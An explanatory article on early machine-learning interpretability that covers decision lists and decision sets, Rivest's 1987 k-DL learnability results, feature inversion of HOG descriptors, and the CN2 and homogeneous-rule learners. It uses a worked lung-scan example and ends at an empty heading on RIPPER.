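# Decision lists, decision sets and inverted features: early methods for interpreting machine learning models

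## Two ways to make a model understandable

Decision lists, decision sets and feature inversion are techniques for finding out what a machine learning model does with its input. A decision list or decision set is itself a model, made up of a few if-then rules that an algorithm learns from data and a person can read. Feature inversion, a computer vision technique, takes the numbers that a vision system computes from a photograph and produces a picture that yields roughly the same numbers, so that a person can see what information the system had. Work on decision lists began in 1987 and work on feature inversion in 2001, before most research on the insides of large neural networks, and both continue.

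A classifier is a function that takes a description of a case and returns one of a fixed set of labels. The case might be a patient, and the labels "scan" and "no scan". The description gives a value for each of several attributes, such as age 62, smoker yes and respiratory illness no. Written as numbers in a fixed order, these values form a feature vector, here (62, 1, 0). Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, write a classifier as h(x) = y, where x is the feature vector, y the label and h the model. A learning algorithm chooses h from a family of functions so that it makes few mistakes on the training data, which are feature vectors with the correct labels attached. A model can do well on its training data by memorising them, so researchers measure its accuracy on test data, which are labelled cases not used in training.

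The choice of family decides how readable the result is. A linear classifier multiplies each number in the feature vector by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. With three attributes a person can read such a model at a glance: a large positive weight on smoking pushes smokers towards a scan. With three thousand weights nothing is hidden, exactly, since anyone can print them all. But whether any one of them matters for a given case depends on what the others add up to, and people cannot hold that many things in mind. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, cites the classic psychological estimate of seven items at once, give or take two. Neural networks make matters worse by feeding weighted sums into further weighted sums, layer after layer, until a single weight no longer attaches to anything with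 a name. Rudin's term for a function too complicated for any human to comprehend is a black box. (She also applies it to models that a company keeps secret, which is a different problem with different remedies.)

### One patient, three models

Rule models have few parts, each with a name. The smallest part is a predicate, a single test on one attribute, such as "age at least 50". A rule joins one or more predicates with "and" and assigns a label. There are several ways to organise rules into a classifier, and their differences are easiest to see when the resulting classifiers all compute the same function.

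Suppose a clinic wants to scan the lungs of smokers who either have a respiratory illness or are at least 50, and of nobody else. The attributes come from a medical example by Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, in *Interpretable Decision Sets*; the policy is invented for illustration and is not medical advice. As a decision tree, it is a series of questions in which each answer determines the next question:

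```
Smoker?
  no  -> no scan
  yes -> Respiratory illness?
           yes -> scan
           no  -> Age at least 50?
                    yes -> scan
                    no  -> no scan
```

A decision list is a chain of rules joined by "else if". The first rule that applies decides, and the last line catches everyone left over:

```
if respiratory illness and smoker   then scan
else if age under 50                then no scan
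else if smoker                      then scan
else                                no scan
```

(Theorists sort lists by the length of their rules. This one has at most two predicates per rule, which puts it in the class they call 2-DL.) A decision set drops the "else". Its rules stand in no order, and a default label covers the patients to whom no rule applies:

```
if smoker and respiratory illness   then scan
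if smoker and age at least 50       then scan
default                             no scan
```

Under all three models, the 62-year-old smoker with no respiratory illness gets a scan, but a reader has to work out why in a different way for each.

In the tree, the reader follows a single path and can ignore the other branches. The path gives the reason as "smoker, no respiratory illness, at least 50". That is correct, but the second condition is unnecessary because the patient would get the scan even if she had a respiratory illness. In *No silver bullet*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023) give more extreme examples. In a tree for a tic-tac-toe dataset, they find a path that tests five features when two of them are enough to determine the answer. They also cite a proof that, for any number of features, a tree can have a path that tests all of them when one would be enough.

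The list is easier to misread. The reader starts at the top, finds that the illness rule and the under-50 rule don't apply, and reaches "else if smoker then scan". The patient gets a scan because she smokes, is at least 50 and has no respiratory illness, but the line mentions only smoking. A healthy 40-year-old smoker gets no scan, because the under-50 rule applies to him first. Every additional "else" adds more unstated conditions. Lakkaraju and colleagues make the same point about a list learned from real medical data. One of its rules appears to predict diabetes from body mass index and age alone, but it also depends on two conditions inherited from rules about lung cancer and depression.

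A careful reader can cut some of it away. In a procedure described by Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, the reader starts with the conditions of the rule that applied. For each earlier rule that would have given a different label, the reader then adds one fact that stopped it from applying. For this patient, that gives "smoker", plus "at least 50" to exclude the under-50 rule. The illness rule would also have led to a scan, so it adds nothing. The result, "smoker and at least 50", is correct, and neither condition can be dropped. But the procedure can leave in an unnecessary condition, as Marques-Silva and Ignatiev show with another list, where a rule further down would have supplied the same label anyway. A reader looking for the shortest reason therefore has to check the rules below the deciding one as well as those above it.

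In the decision set, that shortest reason is simply one of the rules, which is the main attraction of the form. But to establish that a patient gets the default label, the reader has to check that no rule applies. Several rules may also apply at once. In this set they don't conflict, because they all recommend a scan. If we add the rule "if age under 50 then no scan", however, a 40-year-old smoker with a respiratory illness satisfies two rules with opposite labels. The model then needs a way to break the tie, and the reader can't tell his label from either rule alone. Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore look for rules with as little overlap as possible, where overlap means the data points that satisfy both of two rules. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev object that this counts only the patients in the dataset, so two rules that share no patient there can still conflict on a new one.

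So calling a model "interpretable" means that a reader could work it out with enough patience. Since 2011, researchers have tested volunteers to see how often real readers get it right.

### From a photograph to a feature vector and back

Photographs don't come with attributes like "smoker". A colour patch of 80 by 80 pixels is 19,200 numbers, and a rule such as "if pixel 4,071 is brighter than 0.3" would be short but meaningless. Vision researchers long dealt with this by using a feature descriptor, a fixed recipe that turns pixels into numbers better suited to recognition, and giving those numbers to the classifier. The most important descriptor here is HOG, the histogram of oriented gradients, which records how strong the edges are in each direction, cell by cell. *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2015) uses a version with 31 numbers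 for each cell of 8 by 8 pixels, so the 80-by-80 patch becomes a vector of 3,100 numbers, which is all the classifier receives.

People designed HOG by hand, and training doesn't change it. Training on labelled photographs sets only the weights of the detector, the classifier that scores a HOG vector for the presence of a car or a person. A neural network trained on photographs learns its features as well, because training sets the millions of weights that produce the numbers passed from one layer to the next. *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2014) rebuilt HOG as a small network with fixed filters, so HOG and a trained network differ less in the kind of arithmetic they use than in whether people or training set the constants.

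The distinction matters when a model makes a mistake. *Inverting and Visualizing Features for Object Detection* (Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues, 2012) opens with a detector that reports a car, with high confidence, in a patch of water. The error could have come from the training photographs, the learning algorithm or HOG. If HOG has turned the water into numbers that closely resemble those of a car, collecting more photographs is unlikely to help. Looking at the 3,100 numbers won't identify the cause, so Vondrick and colleagues turned them back into a picture.

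Recovering a photograph from its feature vector is harder than reversing the steps that produced it, because many different photographs share one vector. Suppose a simple descriptor records only the differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels. A strip of four pixels with brightness 10, 20, 30 and 40 becomes (10, 10, 10), but so does 110, 120, 130 and 140, and every other four-pixel strip that rises in steps of ten. The descriptor discards overall brightness. HOG does too, along with colour, the exact strength of an edge and its exact position within a cell.

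Feature inversion is the search for an image that fits. If φ is the descriptor and y the vector to invert, Vondrick and colleagues state the goal as

$$\phi^{-1}(y) = \underset{x}{\operatorname{argmin}} \; \lVert \phi(x) - y \rVert_2^2$$

or in words: among all images x, find one whose features lie as close as possible to y. For the four-pixel strip this formula has a great many perfect answers and no way to choose among them. Mahendran and Vedaldi therefore minimise a sum,

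$$\ell(\Phi(x), \Phi_0) + \lambda R(x)$$

in which the first term measures the mismatch between the image's features Φ(x) and the target Φ₀, and R(x) is an image prior, a penalty on images that don't look like natural photographs. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts. If the prior for the strip is "average brightness should be near 128, a middling grey", the answer becomes 113, 123, 133, 143. Its features match exactly. Its brightness comes entirely from the prior, and if the original was the nearly black 10, 20, 30, 40, the inverted strip looks quite unlike it.

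The ambiguity can help show which details of an image a neural network ignores. Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed five different pictures from the 1,000 numbers that a network computes from one photograph just before its final output. All five pictures produce nearly the same numbers, so the details that differ between them have little effect on the network's output. *Visualizing Object Detection Features* (Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) later introduced an inversion algorithm that searches for several dissimilar images matching one feature vector.

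### The model itself or a picture of its input

A rule list is meant to be its own explanation. The computer executes the same rules that a doctor reads, so the explanation cannot misdescribe the model. Researchers call such a model inherently interpretable and contrast it with post hoc explanation, in which a separate method explains a finished model. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes predictive accuracy, which is how well the model fits the world as measured on test data, from descriptive accuracy, which is how well the interpretation fits the model. A readable rule list has very high descriptive accuracy but may still be wrong about patients, though a doctor can see what it gets wrong by reading the rules.

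Rudin argues that post hoc explanations inevitably fall short. If a simple explanation agreed with the black box everywhere, it could replace the black box. If it agrees in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%. For high-stakes decisions, she therefore recommends building a readable model from the start, and she denies that this usually reduces accuracy when the data are structured and the attributes meaningful. Murdoch and colleagues more readily accept that restricting a model to a simple form can lower its predictive accuracy on complicated data, with images as their standard example. Rudin grants that deep learning brought major gains in vision, though she thinks some interpretability can be built in there too. HOG detectors left little room for a readable rule model because their raw input was pixels.

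Inversion is an unusual post hoc method because it doesn't try to reproduce the classifier's verdicts. It shows what information the features contain but leaves the 3,100 weights as unreadable as before. A person who recognises a car in the inverted picture has learned something about HOG, but still has to infer how the classifier uses it. The algorithm that produces the picture can also add things that the features lack. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a neural network to recover colour photographs from HOG vectors computed on greyscale versions. The network often coloured sky, sea, grass and trees correctly, but it left some areas grey, including people, and now and then chose a wrong colour. The colour came from regularities in the training photographs, not from the vector, and a viewer who didn't know this could reasonably conclude that HOG stores colour. The network also reproduced light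 and dark regions well, yet the reconstruction hardly changed when Dosovitskiy and Brox made the input image ten times brighter or ten times darker.

An inverted picture can also omit detail that the features preserve. Vondrick and colleagues compared their fast inversion method with a crude one that pastes random triangles onto a canvas and keeps each triangle that improves the result. After running for a few days, the crude method recovered fine detail that the fast one had missed. A blurry patch in an inverted picture may therefore mean that HOG discarded the detail or that the inversion method failed to recover it.

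Researchers can partly check an inversion by running the descriptor on the resulting picture and comparing the new vector with the original. A large difference means the inversion is bad, but a small one does not show that the colours are right, because a descriptor computed from greyscale gives the same numbers for a red car and a blue car of equal brightness.

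## Decision lists as a class that can be learned, 1987

Rivest (1987), in *Learning Decision Lists*, introduced the decision list as a way to write Boolean functions, whose inputs and output are all either true or false. He wanted to know whether a computer could learn such a list from a reasonable number of examples in a reasonable time. The paper uses no volunteers or real data, and only one remark addresses whether people can read the lists. Three years earlier, Leslie Valiant had given a mathematical definition of "learnable", and theorists were looking for the largest class of functions that met it. Rivest proposed a class called k-DL.

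### Terms, clauses and k-DL

Each example has n Boolean attributes, x₁ to xₙ. A literal is an attribute or its negation, written x̄₁ for "not x₁". A term joins literals with "and", so it is the "if" part of a rule, and a clause joins them with "or". Rivest writes a decision list as a sequence of pairs

$$(f_1, v_1), (f_2, v_2), \ldots, (f_r, v_r)$$

in which each f is a term, each v is the label 0 or 1, and the last term is the constant "true", which every input satisfies and which serves as the final "else". The class k-DL contains every function that some decision list computes using terms of at most k literals. The definition limits the length of each rule but not the number of rules.

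Membership depends on the function, so a function may belong to a smaller class than one of its lists suggests. The clinic's scanning policy is an example. The list given for it earlier had two predicates in its first rule, but one predicate per rule is enough. Let x₁ stand for "non-smoker", x₂ for "respiratory illness" and x₃ for "at least 50", and let 1 mean "scan":

$$(x_1, 0), (x_2, 1), (x_3, 1), (\text{true}, 0)$$

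Non-smokers get no scan, then anyone ill gets one, then anyone over the age limit, and nobody else. The policy is therefore in 1-DL. (Rivest uses this very list in one of his proofs, without the patients.)

He compared k-DL with three older classes. A k-DNF formula is an "or" (∨) of terms with at most k literals each. A k-CNF formula is an "and" (∧) of clauses with at most k literals each. The third class, k-DT, contains the functions computed by decision trees of depth k or less, where depth is the number of questions on the longest path. The clinic's policy can be written as the 2-DNF formula x̄₁x₂ ∨ x̄₁x₃ or as the 2-CNF formula x̄₁ ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃). A decision set whose rules all have the same label, with the other label as the default, is equivalent to a DNF formula.

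### Why k-DL contains the others

A k-DNF formula converts directly into a decision list in which each term becomes a rule with label 1 and the default is 0. For k-CNF, Rivest notes that negating a k-CNF formula gives a k-DNF formula, so swapping every 0 and 1 in the list for the negation gives a list for the original. Trees follow from the DNF case, because each path that ends in a leaf labelled 1 is a term with at most k literals, and the tree computes the "or" of those terms.

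So k-DL contains all three classes. Rivest also claimed that, when k is smaller than n and there are at least three attributes, it contains functions that are in neither k-DNF nor k-CNF. The clinic's policy is such a function for k = 1. A 1-DNF formula is an "or" of single facts, so if the policy were one, some single fact would guarantee a scan, and none does. A 1-CNF formula is an "and" of single facts, so if the policy were one, every refusal would follow from a single fact. But a healthy 40-year-old smoker gets no scan, and neither his health nor his age alone rules one out.

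For larger k the proof contained a mistake. An implicant of a function is a term that guarantees the value 1, and it is a prime implicant if dropping any of its literals destroys the guarantee. Rivest assumed that a function with a prime implicant of t literals can have no DNF formula made only of shorter terms. Six years later Kohavi and Benson (1993), in *Research Note on Decision Lists*, showed that this is false. Their counterexample has terms of three literals and a prime implicant, wxyz, of four. One function with these properties is

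$$vwx \lor \bar{v}yz$$

If w, x, y and z are all true, the function is true whatever v is, and this no longer holds if any of the four conditions is dropped. So wxyz is a prime implicant. The formula can leave it out because its two shorter terms already cover every case in which the function is true.

Kohavi and Benson repaired the proof by using only essential prime implicants, those that cover some input no other prime implicant covers. Any k-DNF formula can be rewritten using only prime implicants, because deleting unneeded literals only shortens its terms. The rewritten formula must include every essential prime implicant. So if a function has an essential prime implicant of t literals, every DNF formula for it has a term with at least t literals.

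Their repair also gave a stronger theorem than the original. They found a function in 2-DL that has no DNF or CNF formula with terms or clauses shorter than n. It copies x₁, except when all the other attributes are true, and then it reverses x₁. This list computes it:

$$(\bar{x}_1\bar{x}_2, 0), \ldots, (\bar{x}_1\bar{x}_n, 0), (\bar{x}_1, 1), (\bar{x}_2, 1), \ldots, (\bar{x}_n, 1), (\text{true}, 0)$$

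With 20 attributes, that makes 40 rules, each with at most two literals, whereas a DNF formula would need a term with all 20. The rules can be this short because they are ordered, so earlier rules have already ruled out many cases that a late rule would otherwise have to exclude itself. A list is easy to misread because the late rule doesn't state these exclusions.

### The greedy algorithm

Given a sample of labelled examples, Rivest's algorithm finds a list in k-DL that classifies all of them correctly, or reports that there is none:

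1. If no examples are left, stop.
2. Go through the terms of at most k literals until one turns up for which all the remaining examples that satisfy it have the same label. If there is no such term, report failure and stop.
3. Add a rule to the end of the list with that term and that label.
4. Delete the examples that satisfy the term and go back to step 1.

(The term in step 2 must match at least one remaining example. Rivest leaves this implicit, but without it the algorithm could go on adding useless rules forever.)

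Suppose the sample contains all eight possible inputs to the clinic's list. Written as the values of x₁, x₂ and x₃ in order, 001, 010 and 011 have label 1 and the other five have label 0. With k = 1, and with the terms tried in the order true, x₁, x̄₁, x₂, x̄₂, x₃, x̄₃, the algorithm runs as follows:

| Round | Inputs left | Rule added | Inputs deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all eight | (x₁, 0) | 100, 101, 110, 111 |
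| 2 | 000, 001, 010, 011 | (x₂, 1) | 010, 011 |
| 3 | 000, 001 | (x₃, 1) | 001 |
| 4 | 000 | (true, 0) | 000 |

The result is the original list. In the first round, x₁ is the only term that works. In the second, x₃ would also have worked, and choosing it instead of x₂ would have produced a different list for the same policy.

If some list L in k-DL fits the whole sample, the greedy algorithm always has a term to choose while examples remain. Its early choices therefore cannot prevent it from finishing, as they often do in other greedy algorithms. L still fits after the algorithm deletes some examples, because a list that labels every example correctly also labels any subset correctly. The first rule in L that any remaining example satisfies provides a term the algorithm can choose. No remaining example stops at an earlier rule, so every one that satisfies this rule gets its label from it.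 Those examples all have the same label, so the rule's term passes the test in step 2.

The argument guarantees that the list fits the sample, but not that it is as short as possible. If the algorithm could use two literals and tried longer terms first, it might start with (x₁x₂, 0), which covers only the non-smokers who are ill. It would then need at least one more rule for the other non-smokers, whereas (x₁, 0) covered both groups.

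A list that fits the sample can also be wrong about people outside it. If input 001, the 62-year-old smoker with no respiratory illness, is removed and the algorithm is run again, it stops after (x₁, 0), (x₂, 1) and (true, 0). This list fits all seven remaining inputs but wrongly outputs 0, no scan, for her.

### How many examples are enough

Valiant's definition deals with this by requiring only that the list be probably approximately correct. The learner draws examples at random from a fixed but unknown distribution. Its answer may be wrong on up to a fraction ε of new cases from the same distribution, and with probability at most δ, an unlucky draw may make it worse than that. A class is polynomially learnable if some algorithm can meet any such target, whatever the distribution, with a number of examples and a running time that grow only polynomially (no faster than a fixed power) in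 the size of the problem, 1/ε and 1/δ.

To find how many examples k-DL needs, Rivest repeats an argument by Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth. Call a function bad if its error is greater than ε. A bad function classifies one random example correctly with probability less than 1 − ε, so it fits all m examples with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ. If the class F has |F| functions, the probability that any bad one fits the whole sample is at most

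$$|F|(1-\varepsilon)^m \le |F|e^{-\varepsilon m}$$

The right-hand side is no more than δ when

$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|F| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

With that many examples, any function in the class that fits the sample is good enough, so the greedy algorithm can return the first such list it finds.

It remains to count the lists. With n attributes there are 2n literals. For n = 10 and k = 1, that gives 20 one-literal terms plus "true", or 21 terms. Each can be absent from the list, present with label 0 or present with label 1, and the rules can stand in any order. There are therefore at most 3²¹ × 21! lists, a number whose natural logarithm is about 68.5. For an error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05, the bound is

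$$m \ge \frac{1}{0.1}(68.5 + 3.0) \approx 715$$

Ten attributes have only 1,024 possible combinations, so needing 715 examples saves little. The saving grows with the number of attributes. Twenty attributes have over a million combinations, but the same calculation gives only 1,621 examples. Cutting the failure probability from 0.05 to 0.005 adds about 23 examples to the 715, while halving the permitted error doubles the total.

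The bound is also pessimistic, because it counts lists rather than functions. For instance, a rule placed after "true" never applies, so lists that differ only in such rules compute the same function. For 2-DL with ten attributes, the count of lists exceeds 2¹⁰²⁴, the number of all Boolean functions on ten attributes. Rivest needed only to show that the logarithm of the count grows polynomially in n for any fixed k, so a crude count was enough.

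Later theorists asked whether the number of examples has to grow this way when most attributes are irrelevant. *Toward Attribute Efficient Learning of Decision Lists and Parities* (Klivans and Servedio, 2006) gave an algorithm whose sample size grows only logarithmically with n, but faster than any polynomial in the number of rules.

### What the theorem leaves out

Rivest's method can be slow even though it runs in polynomial time, because step 2 may have to try every term. With 100 attributes, there are 20,101 terms of at most two literals but more than 2.5 billion of at most five. Helmbold, Sloan and Warmuth (1990), in *Learning Nested Differences of Intersection-Closed Concept Classes*, describe the method as an exhaustive search that depends on there being few terms.

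Rivest's algorithm also assumes that every label is correct. If two identical patients have different labels, it reports failure, because no function can fit both. A single wrong label can also disqualify a good term, which the algorithm then has to replace with several narrower ones. Real medical records contain many such errors, and practical rule learners such as CN2, published in 1989, had to accept rules that were right for most examples but not all.

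For human readers, length is the more serious limit. Rivest points out that anyone can fit a sample by turning each example into a rule of its own, and he dismisses such lists as uninteresting because they are as long as the data. His objection concerns prediction: answers that are not short may be poor predictors of future data. He suggests that step 2 could pick the term that accounts for the most examples, but this is a heuristic. Finding the shortest list consistent with a sample is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can always do it unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. (Exact searches for short lists became practical on some datasets about thirty years later.)

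Rivest cites a similar result on DNF formulas. If a learner must return a DNF formula with at most k terms, for k of two or more, then learning is intractable unless P = NP. But every such formula can be rewritten in k-CNF, which is easy to learn. Enlarging the class makes the problem easier because the learner has more acceptable answers to choose from. However, the rewritten formula may have many more parts than the original. Limiting the length of each rule keeps learning easy, but a doctor reading the model would also want a limit on the number of rules, which makes learning hard.

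### The open problems, and a remark about exceptions

Rivest ended the paper with four open problems. He asked whether an algorithm could learn k-DL efficiently from noisy labels, from partial descriptions of the examples, from positive examples only, or incrementally, updating the list after each new example.

Sakakibara (1993) proved in *Noise-Tolerant Occam Algorithms and Their Applications to Learning Decision Trees* that k-DL remains polynomially learnable when the labels contain random errors.

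Missing attributes are harder to handle, and whether decision lists can still be learned depends on what is missing and what the learner must return. According to *On Restricted-Focus-of-Attention Learnability of Boolean Functions*, 1-DL is learnable if and only if at least half of the attributes are visible in each example. In *Learning from Partial Observations*, Michael lets any attributes be hidden and shows that k-CNF and k-DNF remain learnable. He also shows that a restricted family of decision lists does not remain learnable if the learner must return a list of the same kind, assuming RP ≠ NP, a close relative of P ≠ NP. In 2011 he was still posing open problems on learning with missing information.

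The question about positive examples has only a partial answer. Helmbold and colleagues report Natarajan's criterion for learning without accepting any negative cases. It requires, among other things, that the intersection of any two functions in the class also be in the class. 1-DL fails this requirement, since it contains "x₁ or x₂" and "x₃ or x₄" but not their intersection. But Rivest's question allows a small error, so a learner may wrongly accept a few negative cases.

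Littlestone, and Helmbold and colleagues, adapted Rivest's method for incremental learning. For 1-DL, the learner starts with every possible rule on one level, 42 rules for ten attributes. It predicts with any applicable rule from the highest level that has one, and after a mistake it moves that rule down a level. The first rule of the true list never causes a mistake, so it never moves. The second can sink at most one level, the third at most two, and so on. If the true list has four rules, the learner makes at most 42 × 4 = 168 mistakes, however many examples it sees. The method doesn't quite meet Rivest's request, because he wanted a list that fits all the examples so far, and the revised levels may misclassify an earlier example.

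Helmbold and colleagues later learned a related form, a general concept minus its exceptions, where the exceptions can have exceptions of their own, to any depth. Their basic algorithm first finds the narrowest term that covers every positive example. For the clinic, that term is "smoker". It then finds the narrowest term that covers the negative examples the first term also covers, and subtracts it. One subtraction is enough here, and the policy becomes "smokers, except those under 50 with no respiratory illness".

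Rivest had noticed the same structure in decision lists. He says a list can be thought of as a general pattern with exceptions, where the early rules are the exceptions and the later ones are the pattern. This is the only remark in his paper that comes close to discussing readability. The clinic's list then makes most sense from the bottom up: nobody gets a scan, except people who are ill or at least 50, unless they don't smoke. But the computer applies the rules from the top, and people usually read in that direction too, so they meet each exception before the rule it qualifies.

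## Greedy rule learners, 1989 to 1998

Rivest's algorithm could not tolerate wrong labels, so it was of little use on real records. In the 1980s the people who most wanted learned rules were building expert systems, programs that apply rules to give specialist advice and explain it. Michie wrote in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* that the critical problem was getting the necessary knowledge from the people who have it. He proposed collecting an expert's decisions on example cases and having a computer work out the rules.

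Experts then had to check those rules, so they had to be able to read them. Michalski (1983), in *A Theory and Methodology of Inductive Learning*, made this a general requirement, the comprehensibility postulate. It holds that a learning program's results should resemble the descriptions a human expert would give of the same cases. A person should be able to understand each component as a single chunk of information and put it directly into ordinary language.

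### CN2

Michalski had also written AQ, the 1969 algorithm from which many rule learners descend. AQ picks one positive example and adds predicates to a rule until the rule excludes every negative example while still covering the chosen one. A single mislabelled patient can force it to add meaningless predicates. Decision-tree learners handled such noise better because they could stop growing a branch when another question no longer helped. *The CN2 Induction Algorithm* (Clark and Niblett, 1989) introduced a rule learner that could also stop early.

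CN2 produces a decision list by sequential covering: it finds one good rule, deletes the training examples that the rule covers, and looks for the next rule among the rest. Rivest's algorithm does this too, but it accepts only rules that make no mistakes on the remaining examples. CN2 tolerates some mistakes and finds each rule by beam search, which keeps several candidates going at once:

1. Start with the empty conjunction, which covers every remaining example.
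2. Extend each conjunction in the current collection by one predicate, in every possible way.
3. Score the results. If one beats the best conjunction so far and also passes a significance test, record it as the new best.
4. Keep the highest-scoring conjunctions (15 in the experiments), discard the others and return to step 2.
5. When no further extension is possible, turn the best conjunction into a rule that predicts the most common class among the examples it covers.

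With a beam of one, the search amounts to growing a single branch of a decision tree. A wider beam also keeps conjunctions that score lower at first but may improve with the next predicate. When no conjunction passes the significance test, CN2 ends the list with the most common class in the training data as the default label.

The score is entropy. If a fraction pᵢ of the covered examples belongs to class i, the entropy is

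$$-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

which is 0 when all the examples share a class and 1 when they split evenly between two. Lower is better. Clark and Niblett chose it over the percentage correct because it also takes account of how the mistakes are distributed. A rule that is 70% right has an entropy of 0.88 if all its mistakes fall in one other class, and 1.36 if they spread evenly over three. Mistakes in a single class are easier to fix, since one more predicate may separate the two classes.

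The significance test asks whether the rule could have got its result by luck. It computes

$$2\sum_i f_i \ln\frac{f_i}{e_i}$$

where fᵢ is the number of covered examples in class i, and eᵢ is the number to expect if the rule had picked the same number of examples at random. Suppose there are two equally common classes and a rule covers five examples, all of one class. The expected number is 2.5, so the statistic is 2 × 5 × ln 2, or 6.9. That just clears the 99% threshold of 6.6. A rule that is right on four out of four scores 5.5 and fails.

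Clark and Niblett compared CN2 with ASSISTANT, which learns and prunes decision trees, and with AQR, their basic reconstruction of AQ. They used data from an oncology institute in Ljubljana on 148 lymphography patients, 286 breast cancer patients and 339 patients with a primary tumour in one of 22 places in the body. The table shows accuracy on test data, averaged over five random splits, and model size, measured in predicates for rules and nodes for trees.

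| Learner | Lymphography | Breast cancer | Primary tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common class only | 56%, size 1 | 71%, size 1 | 26%, size 1 |
| ASSISTANT, pruned | 78%, size 36 | 68%, size 44 | 42%, size 52 |
| AQR | 76%, size 76 | 72%, size 208 | 35%, size 562 |
| CN2, 99% threshold | 82%, size 12 | 71%, size 4 | 36%, size 19 |

CN2's lists are far smaller than AQR's and about as accurate or better. On breast cancer, AQR fitted its training data perfectly but got 72% of the test cases right, so most of its 208 predicates fitted chance patterns in that data. Clark and Niblett concede that the comparison is unfair to AQ, which people normally used with extra pruning steps. But CN2's four predicates did no better on breast cancer than predicting "no recurrence" for everybody, so the list may have been short because there was almost nothing to find.

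The significance test also let through some rules that fit only noise. Clark and Niblett made artificial data with twelve two-valued attributes and randomised all of it, so the correct output was only a default label. CN2 still produced lists with 28 predicates on average, because it tests so many conjunctions that some pass by chance even at a 99% threshold.

### The Laplace estimate and unordered rules

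Entropy is biased towards rules that cover few examples. A rule that covers only one example gets a perfect score, and the significance test only partly corrects this. Clark and Boswell describe one rule that is right on 1,000 of 1,001 examples and another that is right on five of five. Both pass the significance test at the 99% level, and CN2 picks the rule that covers five examples.

In 1991 Clark and Boswell, in *Rule Induction with CN2*, replaced entropy with the Laplace estimate of a rule's accuracy on new cases,

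$$\frac{n_c + 1}{n_{tot} + k}$$

where the rule covers n_tot examples, n_c of them belong to the class it predicts, and there are k classes in all. This is the ordinary percentage correct after adding one imaginary example of each class. Take two classes, a rule that is right on 3 of 3 examples and a rule that is right on 28 of 30. On the training data they score 100% and 93%. The Laplace estimates are (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 80% and (28 + 1)/(30 + 2) = 91%, so the order reverses. A rule with no mistakes would have to cover nine examples to beat 28 out of 30.

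Over twelve datasets, with 20 random splits each, the change raised CN2's average accuracy from 67.7% to 74.0% and cut the average list from 68 predicates to 50. C4.5, the standard tree learner of the time, averaged 74.6%, which was not significantly different from CN2's result. On two of the datasets, CN2's ordered lists still did worse than always predicting the most common class. Clark and Boswell show how this can happen with an example in which 70% of patients belong to one class and the attributes are pure noise. A list that memorises every patient predicts that class 70% of the time and is right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Always predicting the common class would be right 70% of the time.

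Their other change was meant to make the rules easier to read. An expert checking a rule far down a decision list must keep every earlier rule in mind, so they added a version of CN2 that learns a decision set. This version takes each class in turn and searches for rules that predict it. After finding a rule, it deletes only the examples of that class that the rule covers. The examples of other classes stay, so the conditions of each later rule must still exclude them.

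When rules predict different classes for a new case, CN2 adds up the training examples of each class that those rules covered. Suppose an animal is large, beaked, feathered, two-legged and flightless. One rule predicts bird and covered 13 birds and no elephants in training. Another predicts elephant and covered 2 birds and 10 elephants. A third predicts bird and covered 20 birds. The totals are 35 birds and 10 elephants, so CN2 predicts bird.

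The decision sets averaged 76.1% accuracy, slightly better than the lists, perhaps because a vote among several rules can offset the mistakes of any one. But they needed 110 predicates on average, compared with 50 for the lists, because no rule could depend on earlier ones. Applying a strict significance test reduced the sets to 37 predicates and their accuracy to 73.6%. Each rule in a set can be understood on its own, but there are more rules to read, and no single rule explains the result of a vote.

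### Homogeneous rules

Segal and Etzioni, in *Learning Decision Lists Using Homogeneous Rules* (1994), analysed a difficulty that affects any greedy rule learner. The learner finds rules one at a time, but the accuracy of the list depends on how they perform together. Suppose there are 100 patients and two rules, each of which covers 50 patients and is right about 40 of them. If the rules cover different patients, the list is right about 80 out of 100. If 40 patients satisfy both rules, the first rule in the list decides all 50 of its patients and gets 40 right. The second rule is left with 10 patients, and in the worst case these are the 10 it gets wrong. The list then covers 60 patients and is right about 40, or 67%, although each rule is still 80% accurate by itself.

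Sequential covering deletes the examples each rule covers, so it evaluates the next rule only on the patients who will reach it. Segal and Etzioni point out that later rules then have fewer examples to learn from, that a poor early choice is permanent, and that the reader can't interpret a rule without its predecessors.

They proposed building lists only from homogeneous rules, whose accuracy stays the same whatever further predicates anyone adds to their conditions. In the clinic's scanning policy, "if smoker then scan" is not homogeneous because it is always right for smokers of at least 50 and always wrong for healthy younger smokers. "If non-smoker then no scan" is homogeneous because it is right for every subgroup of non-smokers. It would remain homogeneous if someone flipped one label in ten at random, because it would then be 90% accurate in every subgroup. An earlier rule in the list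 can cover some of a homogeneous rule's patients without changing its accuracy on the others. Rivest's algorithm avoided the overlap problem because its rules make no mistakes, and all such rules are homogeneous.

Requiring homogeneous rules does not exclude any classifier. A rule that is not homogeneous can be split in two by adding a predicate to one half and its negation to the other, and the splitting can continue until every piece is homogeneous. Segal and Etzioni also proved that if a list contains, for each possible example, the most accurate homogeneous rule that covers it, then sorting those rules by accuracy gives the most accurate possible decision list. The proof assumes that the true accuracies are known, but their program, BruteDL, had to estimate them with the Laplace formula. It searched every conjunction up to a fixed length, usually three to five predicates.

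The results were mixed. BruteDL beat C4, a tree learner, 82.0% to 69.6% on lymphography and 100% to 80.6% on an artificial problem that is notoriously hard for trees. It lost 62.0% to 69.2% on glass identification, where searching for long enough rules would have taken too much computation. Segal and Etzioni admit that such a massive search should have done better. Part of the trouble was the check for homogeneity, which compares a rule with all its extensions and allows a 0.5% chance of a false alarm each time. If the comparisons were independent, a rule with 100 extensions would have a 39% chance of failing by accident. A more lenient check improved the results on voting records and breast cancer but worsened them on primary tumours.

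### RIPPER

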